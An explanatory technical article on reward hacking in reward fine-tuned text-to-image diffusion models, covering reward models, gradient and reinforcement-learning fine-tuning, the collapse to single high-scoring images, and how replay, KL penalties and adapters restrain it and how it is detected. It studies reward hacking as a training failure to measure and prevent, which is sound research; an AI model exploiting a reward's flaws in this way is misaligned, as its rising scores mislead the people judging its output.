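# Original training data and low-rank adapters as restraints on reward hacking in text-to-image models

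## How reward fine-tuning works and why it needs a restraint

A text-to-image model is a neural network that produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Developers first train it on a very large collection of captioned images, mostly from the web, so its pictures come to resemble those images, including the dull and careless ones. Reward fine-tuning is a further stage of training, meant to make the model produce pictures people like. It needs a second network, the reward model, which has learned from human judgements to score images. The text-to-image model before this stage is called the base model, and the score that fine-tuning is meant to raise is called the target score.

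The reward score only approximates what people want. If training pushes hard enough, the score keeps rising while the images get worse, drift away from the prompt or all start to look alike, which is called reward hacking. Two common restraints that need few extra resources are to keep training on image-text pairs with the original loss, and to freeze the original weights and train only a small addition to them, called a low-rank adapter. How much either helps depends on what goes wrong without them.

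### From noise to an image

Most of the models in question are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise. A training step takes an image x₀ with its caption c, picks a random timestep t, and mixes the image with Gaussian noise ε. The network, ε_θ, receives the mixture and has to predict the noise. The diffusion loss is the squared error of that prediction, which Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, write in a form equivalent to this:

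L(θ) = E ‖ε − ε_θ(αₜx₀ + σₜε, c, t)‖², with σₜ = √(1 − αₜ²)

The average runs over images, timesteps and draws of noise. At small t the mixture is nearly the clean image; at large t it is nearly pure noise. Nothing in the formula concerns whether anyone likes the picture. (Flow models, a newer family, use an equivalent loss.)

Generation reverses the noising process, starting from pure noise, x_T. At each step, the network uses the prompt and the current noisy image, xₜ, to predict the noise, ε_θ. Removing that noise gives a rough estimate of the finished image, x̂₀ = (xₜ − σₜε_θ)/αₜ. The sampler then adds back slightly less of the predicted noise, xₜ₋₁ = αₜ₋₁x̂₀ + σₜ₋₁ε_θ, and repeats the process, typically for 50 steps. This version is deterministic once the starting noise is fixed; other samplers add a little fresh noise at each step. Stable Diffusion 1.4, the base model in many of the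 experiments, performs these steps on a compressed representation, which a decoder then turns into pixels.

### Where the scores come from

Four reward models recur throughout the research. The oldest is the LAION aesthetic predictor, a small network on top of CLIP, a network that places images and texts in one shared vector space. The predictor scores an image without using the prompt. According to *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026), its training set held 428,632 images with ratings from 1 to 10. About 60% were photographs from an online photography competition, 34% were AI-generated pictures that enthusiasts had made and rated, and the rest were images with logos and lettering, which 18 volunteers rated. The resulting preferences are narrow. When Taylor and colleagues used the predictor to score a large collection of paintings, 208 of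 214 works by Edouard Cortès, a painter of city views, reached 6.5 or more, compared with one of 762 Picassos and none of 4,968 abstract paintings.

The other three do see it, and they learned from comparisons instead of ratings:

- ImageReward comes from Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*. Trained annotators ranked several images for each of 8,878 prompts by real users, which gave 136,892 compared pairs.
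- HPSv2 comes from Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*. Its dataset has 798,090 choices over 433,760 images, the work of nine generators plus some real photographs. Fifty paid labelers did the ranking, and for the training portion a single person ranked each group of four.
- PickScore comes from Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*. Visitors to a web application typed their own prompts and chose between two images, or declared a tie; 583,747 such examples went into training.

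All three work on the same principle. The network scores each image in a pair, and training adjusts it until the difference between the scores predicts which image the person chose. On unseen prompts, PickScore agreed with the user 70.5% of the time, compared with 56.8% for random guessing and 68.0% for human annotators who did not know what the user had in mind. ImageReward reached 65.1% on its own test set. These figures are respectable for a matter of taste, but both models still rank many pairs wrongly. The tests also used typical generator output, while reward fine-tuning pushes a generator toward pictures with unusually high scores, on which no one has checked the reward model.

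### Two ways to raise the score

Whatever the reward model, fine-tuning aims to maximise the expected score J(θ) = E[r(x₀, c)], where x₀ is the image that the generator makes from prompt c and random starting noise. There are two main ways to do this.

One way to fine-tune a generator on a reward is to use the reward's gradient. The reward model is a neural network, so one can compute how its score would change if each pixel changed slightly, then trace that change back through the decoder and the denoising steps to the generator's weights. Clark and colleagues call their version DRaFT. Tracing back through all 50 steps takes a lot of memory. It also works badly, because the gradients explode as the chain grows longer. On the HPSv2 benchmark, where Stable Diffusion 1.4 averages 0.2695, DRaFT reached 0.3033 when it traced back through every step and 0.3467 when it traced back through only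 the last one. ReFL, an earlier method that Xu and colleagues built along with ImageReward, stops at a random step between the 30th and the 40th of 40, predicts the finished image from there in one jump, and sends the gradient back through only that jump.

The other route, reinforcement learning, treats image generation as a series of decisions. The state is the current noisy image with its timestep and prompt, the action is the move to the next, less noisy image, and the reward arrives only at the end. If the sampler adds fresh noise, each move is a draw from a Gaussian distribution, so its probability is easy to compute. A policy-gradient algorithm generates a batch of images, scores them, and raises the probability of the moves that led to above-average scores. The best-known example is DDPO, which Black and colleagues introduced in 2023.

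Reinforcement learning can use any reward that returns a number, even one with no gradient, but it is less efficient. Clark and colleagues report that their method raised the aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than DDPO did. Reinforcement learning can also be unstable. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *PRDP* that DDPO did well on 45 prompts but broke down on more than 100,000, where its HPSv2 score on the training prompts ended at 0.2464, below the base model's 0.2685. They attribute this to DDPO's need for a good estimate of each prompt's average score, which is hard to get when it sees each prompt only about five times.

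### Why the optimum is a single picture

Suppose a generator can make only three pictures for a prompt, with scores of 5, 6 and 7. If it makes each equally often, the expected score is 6. Moving probability from either of the first two pictures to the third raises the expected score, which keeps rising until the generator makes the third picture every time.

In *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024) prove that, among all possible distributions over images, the one with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on the highest-scoring image for the prompt. If several images tie for the top score, any split among them is optimal. The proof holds for any training method and any reward. It assumes that the model can represent any distribution, which a real network with a finite number of weights cannot,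 so a real run may not reach this limit, but it can come close. When Clark and colleagues trained only a low-rank adapter, with the aesthetic predictor as the reward and the names of 45 common animals as prompts, the pictures improved at first and then collapsed into near-copies of one another.

The two groups disagree about the cause. Clark and colleagues argue that reward hacking "points to deficiencies in existing rewards", and that a fast optimiser is useful partly because it exposes them. They tried to fix the reward by switching off a random part of the aesthetic predictor, up to 95%, at each evaluation, but the collapse still happened. They also added a bonus for images that differed from others in the same batch, which restored some variety but lowered the aesthetic score and could make the images too stylised.

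Jena and colleagues reply that collapse comes from maximising an expected score, whatever the score is, and not from a fault in the reward. This also explains why the first repair, randomly removing parts of the reward model, failed. On average, the result is still a reward model with its own highest-scoring image.

Jena and colleagues have the stronger argument about variety. Even a reward that scored single images perfectly would, at the optimum, produce the same picture every time for a given prompt. But their lemma doesn't establish whether that picture is any good, which depends on the quality of the reward. The aesthetic predictor ignores the prompt, so its optimum is one picture for all prompts. A reward model that perfectly measured how well images match their prompts would at least yield a different and faithful picture for each. Reward hacking includes loss of quality and fidelity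 as well as variety, so each side describes part of it.

The lemma also leaves out two kinds of reward that might allow variety. First, it assumes that the reward is not flat at the top. If every acceptable image got the same highest score, a varied generator would be just as optimal as a collapsed one, although the objective would not favour it. Second, the lemma covers only scores for single images, not a bonus for differences between images like the one Clark and colleagues tried. Neither exception helps much with the reward models in common use, which score one image at a time and were not built to produce ties, so something other than the reward has to hold the generator back.

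### What can hold the model back

The collapse argument holds only if the reward is the whole objective, fine-tuning can change the model without limit, and training runs to convergence. Each of the usual restraints removes one of these conditions.

**Replay** keeps the diffusion loss in the objective during reward fine-tuning, so the generator must still predict the noise added to images in image-text pairs. If it forgets how to do this, the loss rises. Xu and colleagues used this approach in ReFL in 2023, alternating updates on the original loss with updates on the reward to avoid rapid overfitting and stabilise training. The images can be real or, in synthetic replay, generated by the base model.

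**A KL penalty** also changes the objective, by subtracting an amount proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the fine-tuned model and the base model. This divergence measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero only when they are the same. For diffusion models, it comes down to the squared difference between the two networks' noise predictions, usually averaged over images that the fine-tuned model is generating (the "reverse" divergence), whereas replay averages over the original training data.

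**A low-rank adapter** restricts how training can change the model. A layer of the base model multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W₀. The adapted layer computes W₀x + BAx, and training changes only B and A, two thin matrices whose product has few independent directions. Because W₀ stays fixed, multiplying BA by an adapter scale between 0 and 1 after training moves the model part of the way back towards the base.

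**Early stopping** ends the run before the target score peaks, or uses a copy of the model saved before that point. It adds no work to training, but choosing the stopping point requires a measure other than the target score.

The KL penalty is the only one of the four with a simple formula for where it leads, and so it makes a useful standard for the rest. The objective for a prompt c is now

E[r(x, c)] − β · KL(p ‖ p_base),

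where p is the fine-tuned model's distribution over images and β sets the strength of the penalty. Define a new distribution q, which takes the base model's probabilities and reweights them by the reward:

q(x | c) = p_base(x | c) · exp(r(x, c)/β) / Z(c)

Z(c) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting q into the objective gives β log Z(c) − β · KL(p ‖ q). The first term does not depend on p, and the second is largest when the divergence is zero, so the optimum is p = q. This is the base probability times exp(reward/β), divided by Z(c).

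If the base model makes two images equally often and their scores differ by one point, the optimal model with β = 1 makes the better-scoring one about 2.7 times as often as the other. With β = 0.1, the ratio is about 22,000. As β approaches zero, the distribution concentrates on the highest-scoring image that the base model can make, and as β grows, it returns to the base model's distribution. For any β above zero, the optimal model can produce exactly the same images as the base model, only with different probabilities. Because the formula doesn't distinguish deserved high scores from mistaken ones, a larger β limits real improvement as well as hacking.

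### A test on forty-five animals

Deng and colleagues built their training method on this formula. Take logarithms for two images a and b from the same prompt, subtract, and the unknown constant Z(c) drops out:

log[p(a)/p_base(a)] − log[p(b)/p_base(b)] = (r(a) − r(b))/β

PRDP generates images in batches and trains the generator by regression until the left side matches the right for every pair. In practice, it uses the probability of the whole denoising path because no one can compute the probability of the final image alone. The penalty is therefore part of the method, and varying β shows the penalty's effect.

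The test used a reward that is easy to cheat, the LAION aesthetic predictor, and its prompts were the bare names of 45 common animals. Training updated all the weights of Stable Diffusion 1.4's denoising network over 250 rounds, each with 512 scored images. DDPO, which has no KL penalty, ended up producing much the same picture for every animal, regardless of the prompt. PRDP with β = 0.1 did the same, with even higher aesthetic scores. With β = 10, PRDP still raised the aesthetic score well above the base model's, but each picture showed the animal in the prompt. Scores on HPSv2 and PickScore, which were not used in training, rose as β rose.

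The comparison between the two settings of PRDP is more informative than the one with DDPO, which differs from PRDP in its algorithm as well as in its lack of a penalty. The code that Deng and colleagues print averages the log-ratios over the 50 denoising steps, whereas the formula adds them up. If the experiment used that code, their β of 10 corresponds to 0.2 in the formula, at which one extra point of aesthetic score makes an image about 150 times as likely. That would explain how training could still produce a clear gain with such a large β. In any case, β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the reward. The same researchers set it to 0.00003 or less for HPSv2 and PickScore, whose averages moved by only a few hundredths in training.

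The test is small, with one base model and the same prompts for training and evaluation. Its kind of hacking is also unusually easy to see, because a picture without the animal is plainly wrong. When Clark and colleagues trained on HPSv2 and PickScore, which do take the prompt as input, the overfitted models instead lost variety and photorealism, and the target score did not reflect the loss.

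## Telling real improvement from reward hacking

The target score can rise while the images get worse, so judging a run requires other measures, preferably chosen before training starts. Someone who checks a dozen measures afterwards can usually find one that improved. A measure used to pick the best checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) is also no longer a neutral test of that checkpoint. The usual measures, each of which can miss a failure that another would catch, are scores from other reward models, FID, measures of variety, blind human votes, and the diffusion loss on images kept out of training.

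### Scores kept out of training

The easiest check is to score the generated images with a held-out reward model, one not used in training. If fine-tuning has exploited a quirk of the target reward model that the held-out model does not share, the held-out score stalls or falls while the target score climbs.

The check fails when both models have the same quirk, and the common reward models are closely related. The LAION aesthetic predictor, HPSv2 and PickScore are all built on CLIP. The aesthetic predictor gives the same score to any two images that CLIP maps to the same vector, however different they look to a person. HPSv2 and PickScore were made by training CLIP further, which changes what they respond to, but both probably keep some of its blind spots. Two reward models trained on the same kinds of picture may also both overrate the strange pictures that fine-tuning produces, since neither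 was trained on pictures like those. Training on HPSv2 and checking with PickScore is therefore a weaker test than it looks. ImageReward is more independent because it builds on BLIP, a different image-and-text network.

Related scores move together in practice. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained Janus-Pro, a model that builds an image piece by piece instead of removing noise. When they used HPSv2 as the target, the aesthetic score also rose, but two scores for how well the image matches the prompt fell. When they used an object detector as the target, its score rose, but the aesthetic and preference scores fell.

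Most of the scores also fail to penalise visible defects reliably, such as warped or duplicated objects. In 202 pairs of images where only one image had such defects, ImageReward gave the clean image the higher score 68% of the time, HPSv2 53% and the aesthetic predictor 42%, where chance would give 50%. HPSv2 and the aesthetic predictor are therefore no use for detecting that a generator has started to produce defects such as extra limbs.

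An average score can also rise while one of its components falls. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale*, trained a video model on the mean of three scores. With one method, the mean rose from 0.41 to 0.72 while the score for fidelity to the prompt fell from 1.69 to 1.50.

### FID and closeness to the original images

FID compares two sets of images, usually generated and real. An image-recognition network turns every image into a feature vector, and the formula compares the mean μ and covariance Σ of the two sets of vectors:

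FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

FID detects a large drift away from the reference images and a collapse across prompts, since a model that always produces the same picture has almost no spread in its image features. If the test uses only one image per prompt, however, FID cannot show whether the model produces the same image every time it is given the same prompt.

FID also doesn't measure what people like. In 2023 Xu and colleagues ranked six text-to-image models by human judgement and by FID, and the rank correlation was 0.09, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. DALL-E 2 had the best FID but came third with the raters, whose favourite, Openjourney, came fifth on FID. CogView 2 came last on both measures, and without it the correlation falls to −0.6.

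The comparison covered only six models, and the researchers rated the images themselves. They rated images made from real users' prompts, while the FID figures came from captions in MS-COCO, a standard collection of photographs. This difference in prompts probably does not fully explain the gap between FID and the human ranking, since average ImageReward scores on the MS-COCO captions had a correlation of 0.77 with that ranking.

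A more basic reason not to treat FID as a measure of quality is that reward fine-tuning is supposed to move the model away from the dull and careless images in its original data, so a successful run may well raise FID. Some papers, such as *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), use the base model's own images as the reference, which makes the base model the ideal by definition. Replay is designed to keep a model close to its original data, so it should produce a good FID whether or not people prefer the images.

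### Variety across seeds and across prompts

A model can lose variety in two ways. It may produce nearly the same image for a given prompt whatever the seed (the number that fixes the starting noise), or it may repeat the same face, style or lighting across different prompts.

To measure variety across seeds, researchers generate several images per prompt and average the distances between their feature vectors. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, did this for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium before and after training with Flow-GRPO. Flow-GRPO applies GRPO to flow models. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that compares images made for the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Over 200 prompts, the average distance among eight images fell from 0.36 to 0.24 after training. The Vendi score estimates how many effectively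 different images a set contains, so for four images it ranges from 1 to 4 (*It's Never Too Late*, 2026). When Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on PickScore with GRPO, the Vendi score on their test set fell from 79 to 37.

Wrong pictures are wrong in many different ways, as Zhang and Liu point out, so a model that makes fewer mistakes also becomes less varied. A drop in variety is therefore not always a loss, and pure noise can score high on a measure of variety. It is safer to measure variety only among images that already pass a test of quality or correctness.

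The name for the wider problem comes from Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, a paper at the 2026 CVPR conference. They define preference mode collapse as a form of reward hacking in which "models converge on narrow, high-scoring outputs". Their benchmark, DivGenBench, has 800 prompts for each of four kinds of variety:

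- Identity: portraits of people of different ages, ethnicities and features. The measure is the average similarity between pairs of faces, according to a face-recognition network, so lower is better.
- Style: pictures in 27 historical art styles. The measure estimates how much of a collection of real paintings the generated ones cover, relative to what a second set of real paintings covers.
- Layout: a given number of objects, drawn several times from the same prompt. The measure is one minus the average overlap between the objects' positions.
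- Tone: scenes with requested lighting or colour. The measure adds up the standard deviations of saturation, brightness and contrast across images.

They trained FLUX.1 Dev, a recent flow model, with Flow-GRPO and a similar method, DanceGRPO. The target was HPS-v2.1, an update of HPSv2. GenEval, in the table below, is a benchmark that uses an object detector to check for the requested objects, counts, colours and positions.

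| Measure | Base model | DanceGRPO | Flow-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS-v2.1 (target) | 0.310 | 0.361 | 0.367 |
| PickScore | 0.240 | 0.241 | 0.239 |
| ImageReward | 1.670 | 1.664 | 1.703 |
| GenEval | 0.663 | 0.522 | 0.517 |
| Similarity of faces (lower is better) | 0.280 | 0.348 | 0.391 |
| Style coverage | 0.179 | 0.130 | 0.044 |
| Layout variety | 0.563 | 0.488 | 0.389 |
| Tonal variety | 0.408 | 0.259 | 0.168 |

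After Flow-GRPO training, style coverage was a quarter of the base model's. PickScore and ImageReward hardly changed, so a team that checked only those two scores would have seen that the model had made little progress but missed the drop in style coverage.

Three of the four measures test whether the model follows explicit requests for variety, so a model that always produced the same suitable image for a given prompt could score well on them. Only the layout measure compares images from the same prompt. But people did notice the loss. When 20 evaluators chose which of five models best showed the requested tonal variety, they picked the base model 26.7% of the time and the Flow-GRPO model 7.7%.

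### Blind votes

Human voters can catch faults that nobody thought to measure. In a fair vote, they do not know which model made which image, the images appear in random order, every model uses the same prompts and seeds, and nobody picks favourite images beforehand.

A single vote is weak evidence. In Xu and colleagues' study, pairs of trained annotators agreed on the better of two images about 65% of the time, and pairs of researchers agreed 71% of the time. A 55–45 split among 100 independent votes could easily be chance, but the same proportions among 1,000 votes would rarely arise by chance. Voters also need to see several images per prompt, because they can't tell from single images whether a model always draws the same picture. The choice of voters matters too. In Ye and colleagues' study, about half of the 15 voters were also authors.

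### An alarm from the diffusion loss

Reward fine-tuning can damage the base model's original ability to predict noise. Comparing the diffusion loss of the base model and each checkpoint on held-out captioned images can reveal this damage. The loss varies a lot with the timestep and noise sample, so every model should be tested on the same timesteps and noise samples.

Ye and colleagues offer a rule of thumb that a checkpoint's outputs are "mostly hacked" if its diffusion loss has risen by more than 10%. They list a steep rise in reward and a sharp fall in its standard deviation as other possible signs. These observations come from their own runs, mostly on large video models. They do not report how often the rule was right, and they say they have not yet found a reliable automatic detector. The threshold may not carry over to other models, because part of the diffusion loss is unavoidable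 (no network can predict random noise exactly), and the larger that part is, the smaller the percentage rise from the same damage.

The loss can also rise for a harmless reason. If people want a model to paint everything in watercolour, it will get worse at predicting the noise in photographs. A low loss can also be misleading when replay is used, because replay trains on that loss. The low value shows that replay reduced the loss as intended, and measuring it on new images rules out memorisation, but neither proves that the generated pictures are good.

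### Comparing at the same target score

All of these measures depend on how far training has gone. A model trained at half the learning rate has usually changed less and hacked less after the same number of steps. Any restraint that slows training will therefore usually seem to reduce reward hacking, even if it only delays it. This matters for replay, which spends part of the training on another loss, and for adapters, which train far fewer weights.

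The following numbers are invented. Each cell gives the target score and then a held-out score.

| Step | No restraint | Half speed | Useful restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 / 50 | 20 / 50 | 20 / 50 |
| 100 | 24 / 54 | 22 / 53 | 23 / 53 |
| 200 | 28 / 52 | 24 / 54 | 25 / 55 |
| 400 | 32 / 40 | 28 / 52 | 28 / 57 |

At step 400, the half-speed run has a higher held-out score than the unrestrained run, 52 against 40, only because it has reached the point where the unrestrained run was at step 200. Stopping the unrestrained run there would have given the same result in half the time. At a target score of 28, the unrestrained and half-speed runs both have a held-out score of 52, while the run with the useful restraint has 57, so only the useful restraint gains anything. Researchers can make this comparison in a real experiment by saving checkpoints throughout each run and plotting the held-out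 score against the target score, with one curve per method. The better restraint has the higher curve. They can plot variety against the target score in the same way.

*Test-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Null-Text Embedding Optimisation* (Kim, Gouk and Hospedales, 2025) includes plots of this kind. Its method, Null-TTA, leaves the generator's weights unchanged and raises the reward by adjusting the vector that represents an empty prompt while the image is being made. The plots show Null-TTA at nine strengths as a curve and each rival method as a point. One rival, DNO, which adjusts the noise instead, had a high target score but lower held-out scores than Null-TTA at a similar target score. Two others, TDPO and DPS, had barely raised the target score and would have looked harmless in a table of held-out scores alone.

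Comparing methods by one pair of target and held-out scores each can still mislead. With PickScore as the target, DNO raised it from 0.218 to 0.289, and another rival, DAS, raised it to 0.258. On the held-out ImageReward score, DNO had 0.396 and DAS 0.871. DNO may be the worse method, or it may only have optimized PickScore harder, and we can't tell which from these results. Kim and colleagues therefore also ran both at several computing budgets, and Null-TTA kept its lead. In their blind vote, however, people ranked DNO's images slightly ahead of those from DAS, so the large gap in ImageReward poorly predicted which images people preferred.

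Final scores are sometimes enough to show that a restraint does more than slow training. Liu and colleagues trained with GRPO on PickScore, with and without a KL penalty. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the penalty raised one variety measure from 0.380 to 0.415 but lowered the reward from 0.593 to 0.550. Slower training could explain both changes. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the penalty raised variety from 0.376 to 0.401 and the reward also rose slightly, from 0.735 to 0.741, so less progress on the reward cannot explain the gain in variety.

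Another useful comparison is with the best of several images from the base model, as ranked by the reward. Zhang and Liu found that on four of GenEval's six skills, one image from the Flow-GRPO model matched the best of 4 to 10 from the base model. Training helped more on spatial relations, such as "a cup left of an umbrella". The share of correct images rose from 16% to 94%, while the base model produced a correct image for only 89% of prompts, even with 128 attempts at each. Because the same detector computed both the reward and the test scores, these results are evidence of better layouts but not of better pictures.

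A version trained without the KL penalty got 92% of all GenEval images right, against 91% with the penalty, but it put the same pale background in every image and produced almost the same composition for every seed.

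## Adding original image-text pairs to the training loss

The simplest way to use replay is to add the diffusion loss to the loss for the reward:

L(θ) = L_reward(θ) + β · L_diffusion(θ)

Here L_reward falls as the target score rises, and β is the weight on the replay loss. Some papers instead put a weight λ on the reward term, so a small λ corresponds to a large β. Replay adds a modest amount of computation, since each replayed image needs one noise prediction and its gradient, whereas each scored image takes 40 or 50 denoising steps to generate.

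The idea comes from language models. In 2022, OpenAI trained InstructGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback, and kept some of the original pretraining text in the training data so that the model would not lose older abilities. Researchers applied the method to image generators the following year. The experiments below are early results from 2023 and 2024, and mostly used versions of Stable Diffusion that newer models have surpassed.

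### Pairs, batches and weights

Models like Stable Diffusion are trained on billions of images from the web, so developers replay only a sample of the original pairs, usually a filtered one. If the sample is too small, the network can memorise it, and the diffusion loss on the sample then stays low even if the model gets worse at everything else.

The developer also decides how many pairs go into each batch and how much weight they get. A half-and-half split is common. The weights are hard to compare across studies because the losses have different scales. One study used 0.5 on the diffusion loss, another used 0.001 on the reward, and a third used 500 on a different kind of loss. To judge how strong the replay was, one would have to compare the sizes of the two gradients after weighting.

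One can add the pair loss and the reward loss and make a single update, or alternate between an update on the pairs and one on the reward. The two methods are nearly equivalent with plain gradient descent and small steps. They can differ with Adam, the usual optimiser, because it divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's recent size. Multiplying one loss by a weight of 0.001 still has an effect if the losses share an Adam optimiser, but has almost none if each loss has its own, because the gradient and the estimate shrink equally.

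### Counts, colours and backgrounds

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback*, wanted Stable Diffusion 1.5 to draw the right number of objects, in the right colours and places. The model made 27,528 images from about 2,700 simple prompts, such as "Two blue dogs in the forest", and people marked each image as good or bad depending on whether it matched. A small network on top of CLIP learned to predict the mark, which gave a reward r between 0 and 1. The fine-tuning loss was

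L(θ) = E_gen[−r(x, c) · log p_θ(x | c)] + β · E_orig[−log p_θ(x | c)]

The first average runs over images that the base model generated, and the second over captioned images from LAION, the web collection used to train Stable Diffusion. For a diffusion model, the diffusion loss replaces −log p_θ. Both terms are therefore ordinary noise-prediction losses, and the reward only weights the generated images.

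This is a gentler objective than maximising the expected reward. With unlimited generated images, the first term alone is lowest when

p(x | c) = p_base(x | c) · r(x, c) / r̄(c)

where r̄(c) is the base model's average reward for the prompt. If two images were equally likely before and have rewards of 0.8 and 0.4, the first becomes twice as likely as the second. Every image with a positive reward remains possible, so nothing in the objective calls for a collapse to one picture.

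Overfitting was a risk because the supply of generated images was limited. Lee and colleagues trained on about 23,000 labelled generated images and 16,000 unlabelled ones, which only the reward model had scored. Each batch held 256 generated images and 256 original image-text pairs, so 10,000 updates went through the generated images about 65 times and the 625,000 original pairs from LAION only about four times.

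The researchers also trained without some of the data. In the table, FID compares images made from 40,504 MS-COCO captions with real photographs, and the reward is an average over 120 test prompts.

| Training data | FID (lower is better) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 13.97 | 0.43 |
| Labelled images | 26.59 | 0.69 |
| Labelled and unlabelled images | 21.02 | 0.79 |
| Labelled and unlabelled images, original pairs | 16.76 | 0.79 |

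Without the original pairs, FID ended 7.05 points above the base model's. Adding them reduced that gap by 4.26 points, or about 60%. Both runs reached the same target reward of 0.79, so slower learning does not explain the difference.

The result is better evidence about drift than about quality, because replay tends to keep FID low whether or not people like the images more. Each setting has only one figure, with no measure of variation between runs and no score from a held-out reward model. The unlabelled images, which the base model had generated, also lowered FID (by 5.57 points) and raised the reward. Perhaps any larger and more varied set would have helped. The experiment does not show whether another 625,000 generated images would have worked as well as the LAION pairs.

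InstructGPT's training used larger batches of original text than of reward examples. Lee and colleagues found that using a larger share of original pairs made little difference, which they attributed to the small size of their set. They do not give the value of β.

For each of the 120 prompts, nine people compared images from the base model with images from the final fine-tuned model, which was trained with replay. On half of the prompts, at least seven of the nine thought the fine-tuned model's images matched the text better. On image quality, at least seven favoured the base model on 15% of prompts and the fine-tuned model on 10%. This loss is small and uneven. On prompts about colours that had appeared in training, the average vote on quality favoured the fine-tuned model by 53.9% to 28.3%.

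A harder comparison used the four highest-reward images out of 16 generated by the base model. The fine-tuned model still did better on matching the prompt, winning a large majority on 20% of prompts, against 10% for the selected base images. But on quality it won a large majority on only 3% of prompts, against 20% for the selected base images. Even with replay, some of its pictures were oversaturated or contained duplicated objects, and images for the same prompt sometimes looked too alike.

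The training was also offline, with all the images generated by the base model before fine-tuning began. The reward model never scored the fine-tuned model's own images, so training could not exploit scoring errors on new kinds of images. The experiment is a fair test of whether replay reduces overfitting to a small set of images, but it provides little evidence about whether replay works when the generator keeps producing new images and is trained to raise their scores.

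### ReFL and its short run

ReFL, which appeared the same year, does train on the generator's new images. Xu and colleagues applied it to Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ImageReward as the target. Each round has two updates:

1. Take 64 captioned images from a 625,000-image subset of LAION, compute the diffusion loss and update the weights.
2. Take 64 prompts by real users, score a predicted image for each, turn the scores into a loss, multiply it by λ = 0.001 and update the weights again.

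*Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, a 2024 survey, writes ReFL as one weighted sum instead. For the reasons given above, the two versions may behave differently under Adam.

People then ranked images from several fine-tuning methods that started from the same base model and used the same reward model. They preferred ReFL's images to the base model's in 58.8% of comparisons on 466 prompts by real users, and in 58.5% on 90 prompts written to be difficult. The reward-weighted method of Lee and colleagues beat the base model in only 39.5% and 43.3% of comparisons on the same two sets, even though the version tested also used replay, with 20,000 original pairs, 20,000 generated images and β = 0.5.

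Xu and colleagues attribute the problem to the image weights. These lie between 0 and 1, so even a bad image gets a positive weight, and training moves the model slightly towards it. Replay doesn't fix this, because it adds good examples without removing the bad ones.

ReFL's success is hard to credit to replay, though. Xu and colleagues' ablations vary the reward model, such as its backbone and the size of its training set, but do not compare ReFL with and without the original loss. The run was also short. If it made a single pass over 20,000 pairs, as it seems to have, the model had about 310 updates from the reward loss and 310 from the original loss. In a related test, ReFL raised the average ImageReward score on users' prompts from 0.11 to 0.61, while picking the best of 64 images from the base model gave 1.34. Since ReFL's score was still so far below that, the model may not have had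 time to hack the reward, with or without replay.

### What happened when ReFL ran longer

In *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024) reimplemented ReFL and three other methods on Stable Diffusion 2, using 1.5 million prompts from real users and training until the reward levelled off. Their ReFL kept the original loss, with as many pairs as prompts in each batch and the same λ of 0.001. Its ImageReward score rose from the base model's 0.17 to 1.29, but it filled its pictures with excessive detail and fine-grained noise. So replay at the published setting did not stop ReFL from hacking the reward once training went far enough. The two studies also used different base models and prompts, but the large difference in target score is the most likely reason the same recipe did well in one and badly in the other.

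Their own method uses policy-gradient reinforcement learning with replay. Each round generates 2,048 images and makes five updates on the reward, then one update on the diffusion loss with 2,048 original pairs. The run converged after about 1,000 rounds, so it used roughly 2 million of the 12 million available LAION pairs and didn't need to repeat any. The loss includes a weight β, but they do not report its value.

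The table shows the scores on users' prompts. RAFT generates images, trains on the ones with the highest rewards and repeats the process. The last column ranks the five methods by how often people preferred their images.

| Method | Replay | ImageReward (target) | Aesthetic score | Human rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 0.170 | 5.783 | – |
| Zhang and colleagues' method | Yes | 0.845 | 5.918 | 1 |
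| Reward-weighted | Yes | 0.438 | 5.821 | 2 |
| DRaFT | No | 0.818 | 5.645 | 3 |
| ReFL | Yes | 1.290 | 5.845 | 4 |
| RAFT | Yes | 0.338 | 5.881 | 5 |

Human raters preferred the images from Zhang and colleagues' method to the base model's 80.3% of the time. ReFL had by far the highest target score but came fourth of the five methods. RAFT came last because its training diverged, although it also had replay. The reward-weighted method came second, with the same β of 0.5 as in the earlier study, where it had lost to the base model. This time it used new images from the base model for 1.5 million prompts instead of a fixed set of 20,000. This change probably mattered more than replay, which both versions had.

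The most useful comparison is between the new method, which uses replay, and DRaFT, because their target scores are close, at 0.845 and 0.818. The new method had a higher aesthetic score and a better human rank. But DRaFT also used the reward's gradient and trained only a low-rank adapter, so replay is one of several possible explanations for the difference. Zhang and colleagues suspect the gradient, which gives a method direct access to the reward model's weak points. However, Hong and colleagues avoided the gradient by using reinforcement learning, with many different rewards, and still got unrealistic images full of artifacts.

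Zhang and colleagues also ran their method without the diffusion loss. With the same seeds and number of updates, this run produced grainier, less realistic portraits than the run with replay. This is the most direct test of replay in online training among these early studies, but the published comparison consists of example pictures without reward scores. The run without replay may simply have increased the reward more in the same number of updates.

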